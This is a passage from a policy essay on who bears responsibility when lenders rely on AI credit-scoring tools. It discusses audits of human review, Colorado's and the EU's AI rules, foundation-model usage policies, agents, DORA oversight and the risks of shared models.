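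The result depends on who invents the applicants. A lender that plants its own errors can make them obvious, for example by giving an applicant with no debts a score of 2, or can warn officers which week the test will run. Officers may also learn to recognise invented applicants. A better test would use real files with one altered fact, prepared by an outside auditor who doesn't tell managers when the files will appear. The auditor would then need access to customers' financial records.

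Both methods may make officers read the files more carefully than usual. This would distort a measurement of reliance, but it matters little to a regulator who mainly wants them to do that reading.

### Auditing the decisions

An auditor could check whether the officer's decisions were right, rather than look at her habits. A trained reviewer would spend half an hour on each of 200 refusals, without seeing the score, and count how many the evidence doesn't support. This would take 100 hours. If ten of the 200 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 3% and 9%.

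A lender can't easily pass such an audit with reviews done for show. Extra signatures and long written reasons don't make a wrong refusal right, and random overrides make decisions worse. But the auditor sees only the records the lender kept. If the lender stops attaching bank letters to its files, the refused applicant's score of 38 will look correct, and so will the refusal. The auditor should therefore contact some applicants and ask what they would have added. Employers' experience under New York's hiring law also suggests that a company shouldn't be able to choose whether to disclose a bad result.

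The audit also can't measure how much the lender relies on the tool. If the tool is excellent and the officer signs everything, the audit will find few wrong refusals, even though the lender relies on the tool almost completely. A regulator might be content with that result, but a reliance rule would still give the developer heavier duties. Auditing decisions is therefore a poor way to decide whether those duties apply, though it is a good way to protect applicants.

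### Presuming reliance

Since the companies control most of the evidence, a law can presume reliance and let them prove otherwise. Germany's highest civil court has done this for credit scores, and Colorado's attorney general has now done it for a much wider range of tools. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. Under these rules, a score or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. Staney explains that to rebut this presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had authority to disagree. He adds that most hiring teams have never written down what their review involves.

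In the earlier illustration, nominal review saved the two companies $140,000 a year because an officer's signature made the decision look human until a regulator proved otherwise. If the regulator can presume reliance, the signature alone saves them nothing. They have to produce evidence that the review was real, and faking it costs more than a signature and exposes them to worse penalties. ZwillGen notes that Colorado's maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, with each consumer counted separately. A company that knowingly breaks the Act also loses any right to sixty days to fix the violation.

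How well this works depends on what counts as rebuttal. Under the Colorado Department of Law's second proposed version, from August, a lender would mainly have to show that its officer had independently reviewed other substantial information. A lender could do that for almost any refusal, because nearly every applicant's file contains something unfavourable, such as a recent change of job, and the lender could cite it afterwards whether or not the officer had thought about it.

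The first version had a stricter example, in which a company could show that it decided on another factor it had documented in advance and applied consistently, such as a minimum grade average for a scholarship. An investigator can check this with a list of applicants. If a lender says it refuses everyone with an income below $20,000, but it approved 30 such people with high scores, it wasn't deciding by the income rule. First opinions, planted errors and trials that hide the score are also good rebuttal evidence, because the company can't create them after an applicant complains.

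The presumption also burdens careful companies. A lender whose officers really read each file now has to prove it, and small lenders may find this harder than large ones. The US Chamber of Commerce complained in October, in Crenshaw's comments, that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. The complaint is reasonable because the value of a presumption depends on whether the evidence it produces is worth the cost of keeping that evidence. The Chamber also asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations, or staged dates. Colorado adopted the rules six weeks before the Act takes effect, which isn't long enough to set up a proper test of reviewers.

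A presumption should also come with a duty on deployers to share their files with the developer, which can't rebut it without them.

### Charging by degree

If duties grow gradually with reliance, the companies have no threshold to stay just below. At $1,500 for each percentage point, understating reliance by five points saves $7,500, whereas under a threshold the same five points might save $150,000. Gradual duties also suit imprecise measurements. The earlier test with 40 planted errors was too small for enforcing a 75% threshold, but it could support a charge based on its estimate of 70%.

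A regulator could encourage better testing by basing the developer's charge on the top of the confidence interval. With 40 planted errors the interval reaches 82%, so the developer would pay $123,000. With 320 it would reach only about 75%, and the charge would fall to $112,500, saving the developer $10,500 a year. The 280 extra errors would cost $5,600 if each took half an hour of someone's time at $40 an hour.

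The companies could still manipulate the average. If reliance means the share of all decisions that the tool changes, a lender can lower it by running the tool on thousands of applicants whom its officers would approve anyway. Measuring only the cases in which the officer and the tool disagree avoids this, but it requires knowing what the officer thought before she saw the tool's answer.

A more basic problem with scaling responsibility to reliance is that many duties can't be divided. A developer can test its tool on more applicants or report more often as reliance grows, but it can't usefully fix 70% of a coding fault. Scaling works best for duties that already involve a quantity, such as the size of a test, the frequency of audits or the amount of insurance.

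### Duties that ignore reliance

The main alternative is to give developers fixed duties based on what a tool is for, regardless of how deployers use its output. The EU's AI Act will do this for credit scoring, and strict product liability does something similar for physical injuries. Every developer of a credit-scoring tool would have to test it for errors and bias, document its limits and correct faults promptly, whether its customers followed the score in 10% of disagreements or all of them.

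A developer would then know its duties before making a sale, and nobody would need to hide scores or invent applicants to find out whether those duties applied. Fixed duties would also cover a biased tool that influences reviewers only slightly, like the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. And neither company could avoid the duties by faking review.

But fixed duties don't reward real review either. In the illustration, the developer would pay for its duties whatever the lender did, so neither the signatures nor real review would save enough to cover its cost, and the lender would drop both. The result would at least be honest, since no officer would take the blame for decisions she had no time to make. But no one would read the bank letter unless another rule, like Colorado's right to a second look, required it. The developer would also have less reason to make its scores easier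 to check.

The other objection is that developers would owe the same duties for uses that do little harm. Suppose a small company sells a scoring tool to eight credit unions for $15,000 a year each, or $120,000 in total. The credit unions approve everyone with a steady income and use the score only to decide whom to call first. Duties costing $150,000 would force the company to stop selling the tool, even though it hardly affects anyone's chance of getting a loan.

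Lawmakers usually respond with an exemption, and the obvious one is for tools that don't materially influence decisions. The AI Act has such an exemption for some uses, though not for profiling. This exemption is itself a reliance threshold, so it again creates a reason to stage review. An exemption for developers with few customers, or for tools used only on small loans, would be cruder because it would miss some harmful tools and burden some harmless ones. But a regulator could apply it by reading sales records and contracts, without having to find out what an officer does in 67 seconds.

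## How would the rule apply to general-purpose models?

Duties based on a tool's purpose suit a credit-scoring tool, which has only one. They are harder to apply to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many deployers adapt to many uses. Suppose the company that sold the lender its scoring tool never trained its own model. Its software sends each applicant's file to a foundation model, which returns a score from 0 to 100. The model misreads "settled" in one applicant's old loan record as "unpaid" and returns a score of 38.

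This tool has two developers. The tool company wrote the instructions and sold the tool to lenders. The foundation developer built the model, perhaps sold access to it through a cloud company, and has probably never heard of the lender. Other customers use the same model to write birthday poems, summarise contracts and rank job applicants. Some check every sentence, while others act on the output without reading it, so an average of their reliance would mean very little. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out, foundation developers don't know how customers will use their models.

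### What the developer can find out

A foundation developer can ask its customers how they use its models. OpenAI once required customers to register their applications, but according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it dropped this requirement in November 2022 and relied on monitoring instead. Since 20 November 2026, companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval. A company that only builds a model into its own application doesn't, so the tool company could serve fifty lenders without telling OpenAI. One of Anthropic's contracts requires customers to answer reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use its services. SCHUFA could have asked its banks in much the same way, as the Bayreuth court noted.

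The developer can also study usage data. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations, and made requests that broke Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002%. In a sample of 250,000, 0.002% is five conversations, so such analysis can find very rare uses.

A foundation developer could check for lending in a similar way. Suppose it reviews a random 1,000 of its 20,000 business customers and finds that 30 use the model to decide on loans. It can estimate that about 600 of its customers do so, with a 95% interval of roughly 420 to 850. It still doesn't know who most of those customers are, but it can no longer call lending an unforeseeable use.

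The developer would learn less about reliance, because the lender keeps the records of its officers' decisions. The instructions sent to the model may give some indication. If the tool company's software instructs the model to write a refusal letter to anyone who scores below 50, the lender probably doesn't expect its officers to do much of the deciding. But a developer that looks this closely is inspecting strangers' financial records, and lenders and applicants may reasonably object. If the developer has published its model for anyone to download, it has no usage data to inspect.

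Complaints are the easiest source of information, but few will reach the foundation developer. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people can report inaccurate, biased or harmful output to the company. A lender also has to tell applicants that it used AI, but it doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. In Colorado, the refused applicant will be able to ask for the name of the tool and its developer, but he will probably get only the tool company's name. The foundation developer will hear about the misread record only if the tool company investigates his complaint and passes it on.

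### When it pays not to look

If the law counts only what a developer actually knows, the developer has a reason not to ask questions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* makes a similar point about companies that monitor their own AI systems. A company that hardly monitors its systems can plausibly claim ignorance, while careful monitoring produces evidence against the company and may oblige it to intervene.

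Colorado's new Act has this problem. Under the Act, a company is a developer if it makes a component for use in a tool that materially influences important decisions, unless the component ends up in such a tool without the company's "actual knowledge". If the foundation developer never checks its 1,000 customers, it can rely on this exclusion for all 600 lenders. If it checks and finds 30, it loses the exclusion for those 30 and has to argue instead that it never designed or marketed its model for such tools.

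The legislature used a better standard elsewhere in the Act. A developer must tell deployers about an update if it "knows or reasonably should know" that the update is likely to affect how the tool performs. Applied to components, this standard would in effect require a reasonable enquiry. A large foundation developer might have to survey uses every year and question its biggest customers, but it wouldn't have to read every file.

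### Chatbots and summaries in Colorado

The Act also excludes some general-purpose chat tools. A tool that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language is outside the Act if it meets two conditions:

1. Nobody contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in an important decision of the kind the Act covers.
2. An acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in such a decision.

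OpenAI's and Anthropic's general policies may not meet the second condition. Both companies let customers use their models in decisions about credit as long as a person reviews the output, but the exclusion, read literally, requires a complete ban. A company could easily write such a ban, and nothing in the exclusion requires the company to enforce it.

A ban also protects a developer that later learns customers are breaking it. The Act's disclosure duties can begin when a developer becomes aware that customers are using its tool for important decisions, but only if that use is consistent with the tool's "intended and contracted uses". If the contract forbids lending, discovering that 600 lenders use the tool doesn't trigger the duties. The Act's liability rules don't cover an unintended use either, as with the credit scores used for hiring.

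Another exclusion covers tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. Suppose the loan officer asks a chatbot to summarise a forty-page file, and the summary leaves out the bank letter. She thinks carefully about everything in the summary and refuses the loan. The chatbot gave her no score or recommendation to resist, but its omission determined the decision. Anthropic's human-review requirement has a similar exception for internal summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation. Both exceptions make sense for most paperwork, but they also exempt a kind of reliance that the officer herself may not notice.

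### Who becomes the provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act depends less on what the foundation developer knows. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as credit scoring, becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on the provider's duties. Here the provider is the tool company, but it would be the lender if the lender had written the instructions itself. The duties apply whether or not the foundation developer knows about either company.

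The original provider normally has to give the new provider information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. As in Colorado, a ban reduces what a developer has to do. A tool company that ignored the ban would have to test the model for use in lending without help from the people who understand it best.

Foundation model developers have their own duties under the AI Act, including documenting how they trained and tested a model and giving information to companies that build on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes these duties as generic. A developer has to document known risks of bias in its training data, but it doesn't have to predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In an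 interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Commission had since asked several companies about their safety practices.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat a model's output as the joint product of its developer and whoever customises it. Customisation ranges from writing a prompt, to connecting the model to a company's own documents, to retraining it on new data. The more a company customises the model, the more the output depends on that company. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the developer of a foundation model generally shouldn't be liable for risks that come only from how someone applies it, with narrow exceptions such as failing to warn about known limitations.

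They also suggest a way to find out whose fault an error was. The foundation developer keeps the original version of the model, and an investigator tests whether it makes the same mistake. If the original also reads "settled" as "unpaid", the error came from the foundation developer. If it reads the record correctly, the fault probably lies in the tool company's instructions or retraining.

This is a good test if it uses the applicant's actual file. Hacker and Holweg would also let a developer cite the original model's good behaviour under standard test conditions, which is weaker evidence. A standard test might include no loan records, or only neatly typed ones, so the model could pass and still misread every scanned statement a lender sends.

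Customisation is also different from reliance. A lender that types "Should I approve this loan?" into an unmodified chatbot has customised almost nothing, but may follow the answer every time. A bank that spends a year retraining a model may then treat its output as one factor among ten. Under Hacker and Holweg's approach, the foundation model's developer has a larger share of responsibility for the lender's output than for the bank's. A reliance rule would give the same result here, but if the bank followed its retrained model completely, that rule would increase the developer's share and Hacker and Holweg's approach would not.

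### Rules that customers can ignore

The usage policies of the large foundation-model developers now contain rules about reliance. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, such as a credit score or a recommendation to approve or refuse a loan, before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer also "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided".

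Anthropic's usage policy covers customers who reach its models through cloud companies, as well as users of other companies' products. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the new version took effect on 12 November and clarified the requirements for areas such as health and finance. The previous year's rules required human review only for output that reached consumers, not for dealings between businesses, so a score that a tool company sent to a lender might not have needed review.

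The current policy lets customers skip human review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. Approving a loan isn't one of them, which is sensible because a loan that someone can't repay may harm them.

OpenAI bars the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and those areas include credit. Its policy doesn't define human review or require the reviewer to be qualified, so the officer who spends 67 seconds on each file would probably satisfy it. Whether she satisfies Anthropic's rule depends on what "meaningfully" means. Neither company is likely to find out whether she complies, because she reviews the files in the lender's office after the output has left the developer's servers.

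Suppose the foundation developer has such a rule, but a third of the 600 lenders ignore it and let the model refuse applicants automatically. The developer can argue that it never invited this reliance. The lenders broke their promises, and it would be strange to hold the developer responsible for conduct it expressly prohibited. Developers would also have less reason to write a prohibition if it never protected them.

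But the developer is paid for every file those lenders send. It can find out roughly how many lenders are breaking the rule, and it can warn them or end their access. Tesla had told drivers to watch the road, but it was still held partly responsible when its own records showed that McGee had repeatedly ignored the instruction. Courts have also discounted disclaimers when a supplier had good reason to expect people to rely on what it supplied anyway.

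A fair compromise would let a ban protect a developer only if the developer makes a reasonable effort to enforce it. If the developer finds 200 lenders with no human review and suspends the worst of them, it should keep its protection against claims arising from the ones it missed. A developer that does nothing for a year and keeps collecting the lenders' fees should lose that protection. Enforcement can also hurt applicants, since a lender that loses access might switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

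The law should also avoid making a ban the easiest option for developers. Colorado's Act places fewer duties on a developer that prohibits lending but never checks whether deployers comply than on one that permits lending, tests its model on loan records and publishes the error rates, even though the second developer has done more for applicants.

### When software acts first

An AI agent may act before anyone reads its output. A lender's agent might request an applicant's documents, order a credit report, calculate a score and send a refusal overnight. The lender relies completely on the agent for each step, at least until someone reviews the work.

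Companies have begun to adapt their rules. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The current version replaces "decisions" with "actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or interests. OpenAI separately tells ChatGPT agent users not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement. Anthropic makes users responsible for everything their agents do through browsers, tools and connected systems.

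The deployer can't escape responsibility just by saying that the software acted by itself. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data-protection regulator rejected the argument because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output.

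Human review of an agent can still take place at other times. Before the agent starts, someone can decide which actions it may take and which need approval. They can also watch it work and stop it, or check afterwards what it did and reverse its mistakes. Whether a later check is good enough depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If the lender holds every refusal for a day and an officer corrects any errors in that time, the applicant loses nothing. If the officer doesn't read the file until a month later, the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

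Anthropic's rules for machinery are stricter than its rules for loans. When a model controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must also enforce built-in limits on speed, force or dose, whatever the model outputs. A lender could build in a similar limit by using ordinary software to block any refusal based on an unpaid loan until someone has checked the original record, so the check wouldn't depend on a tired officer noticing a problem.

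Reviewing an agent's final recommendation may not be enough, because the agent has also chosen what goes into the file. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes agents as having "solution autonomy", meaning that people set the goal but the agent works out how to reach it. If the agent never asked the applicant for a bank letter, an officer could study the file carefully and still miss the mistake. A log of what the agent requested and what it left out would help the officer more than a longer explanation of the score.

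A lender might instead have a second model review the first. This wouldn't count as meaningful human review in Colorado, where the reviewer has to be an individual, but it could still prevent many errors if the two models make different ones. Suppose the first model gets 500 of 10,000 files wrong. If the second catches 80% of those errors, 100 remain. But if both are built on the same foundation model, the second may also read "settled" as "unpaid". If it catches only 20%, 400 remain.

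Automated review therefore changes whom the lender relies on more than how much it relies on AI. If one developer supplies both models, the lender depends on that developer for both the answer and the check on it. This is a reason to expect more of the developer, even if the second model makes the system safer than a hurried officer would.

### Many firms, one supplier

So far, reliance has meant how closely one deployer follows an output. Financial regulators also consider how many firms depend on the same supplier. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they can directly oversee technology companies that are "critical" to the financial sector. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the designation rests on four criteria, which are roughly:

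- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the financial firms that depend on it are;
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

The third criterion is an explicit reliance test. It also deals with intermediaries, since a supplier can't avoid it by selling through somebody else.

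Under DORA, regulators collect information from a supplier's customers, so they don't have to rely on what the supplier knows. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, then assessed the suppliers and gave those they considered critical a chance to respond. On 18 November 2025 they published a list of 19 critical suppliers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

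The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". In July 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* predicted that major AI providers would come under this regime by the end of the year and have governance duties much like those of the financial firms they supply.

The developer of a foundation model could meet the DORA criteria if enough banks built important services on its model. But DORA oversight mainly checks whether a supplier can manage technology risks and keep its services running. A model that was always available but misread every settled loan might pass such a test. Regulators could still borrow DORA's use of registers. If each lender had to record which foundation model its tools used and for what decisions, a regulator could combine the registers and tell the developer about all 600 lenders. The developer would then have little reason to avoid checking how heavily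 lenders rely on its model.

### The same mistake everywhere

Wrong outputs can also do more harm when many deployers share a model. Such sharing is known as algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can destroy.

Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders. Every lender's model wrongly gives 5% of them a low score, and every lender follows its model completely, so each lender wrongly refuses 5,000 people. If the ten models make unrelated mistakes, almost certainly nobody is refused by all ten lenders. If the lenders share one model, they all refuse the same 5,000 people, who then can't borrow from any of them.

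Real review at each lender makes a surprisingly large difference if officers sometimes notice a wrong score and approve the loan, independently of officers at other lenders.

| How often each lender follows a wrong low score | People refused by all ten lenders, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 |
| 95% | about 2,990 |
| 80% | about 540 |
| 60% | about 30 |

When reliance falls from 95% to 60%, each lender makes about a third fewer wrongful refusals, but the number of people whom every lender refuses falls by 99%. No lender can see the second drop from its own records, but the foundation developer or a regulator might. This is an argument for giving the developer duties based on total reliance on its model as well as on how any one customer uses it.

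The illustration exaggerates both extremes. Models from different companies learn from overlapping data, so their mistakes are partly related. Tools that share a foundation model may behave differently because their makers gave them different instructions. The two equally accurate models in the admissions experiment ranked most applicants quite differently, which suggests that people rejected by one model can have a real chance with another.

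*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that agents built on similar foundation models might act in the same way. Its main concern is financial markets, where these agents might all sell at once without any agreement between the firms that use them. It also suggests that systems for monitoring online content could all make the same mistakes about what to remove. These are predictions, and the paper doesn't measure how often such convergence happens.

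### Developers or deployers?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

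Several experts argued that preventing problems in the model is more effective than dealing with them in each use. Saeri and colleagues add that for the most severe risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, deployers would act too late or on too small a scale. They also warn against relying on developers' goodwill for safety, because a developer that slows down to improve it bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else.

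This is useful evidence of what experts expect, but it doesn't establish who should compensate a refused applicant. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a developer could score highly partly because it has the most skilled engineers. The experts also rated each group separately, so a 5 for developers took nothing away from anyone else. And a mistaken refusal is very different from a cyberattack, because the lender can prevent it by reading one letter. (An Australian bank funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the results.)

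There is a strong case for leaving most responsibility for individual decisions with deployers. The lender controls how its officers use the scores, and the foundation developer earns very little from each decision. Suppose the developer charges two cents to process a file, and one file in a thousand leads to a wrongful refusal that costs the applicant $5,000. The expected loss is $5 per file, or 250 times the developer's fee. If the developer had to pay for every such loss, it would have to charge far more or stop serving lenders.

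That might not be a bad result, because the applicant currently bears the $5. But the tool company and the lender earn more from each loan, know what the score is for and can do more to prevent careless use of it, so it is usually better for them to pay when the problem comes from the instructions, the missing documents or the 67 seconds.

The argument is weaker when the model makes the same error for every customer. If each of the 600 lenders had to spend $10,000 on tests to discover that the model misreads "settled", the total would be $6 million. The foundation developer could find the error once and correct it for all of them.
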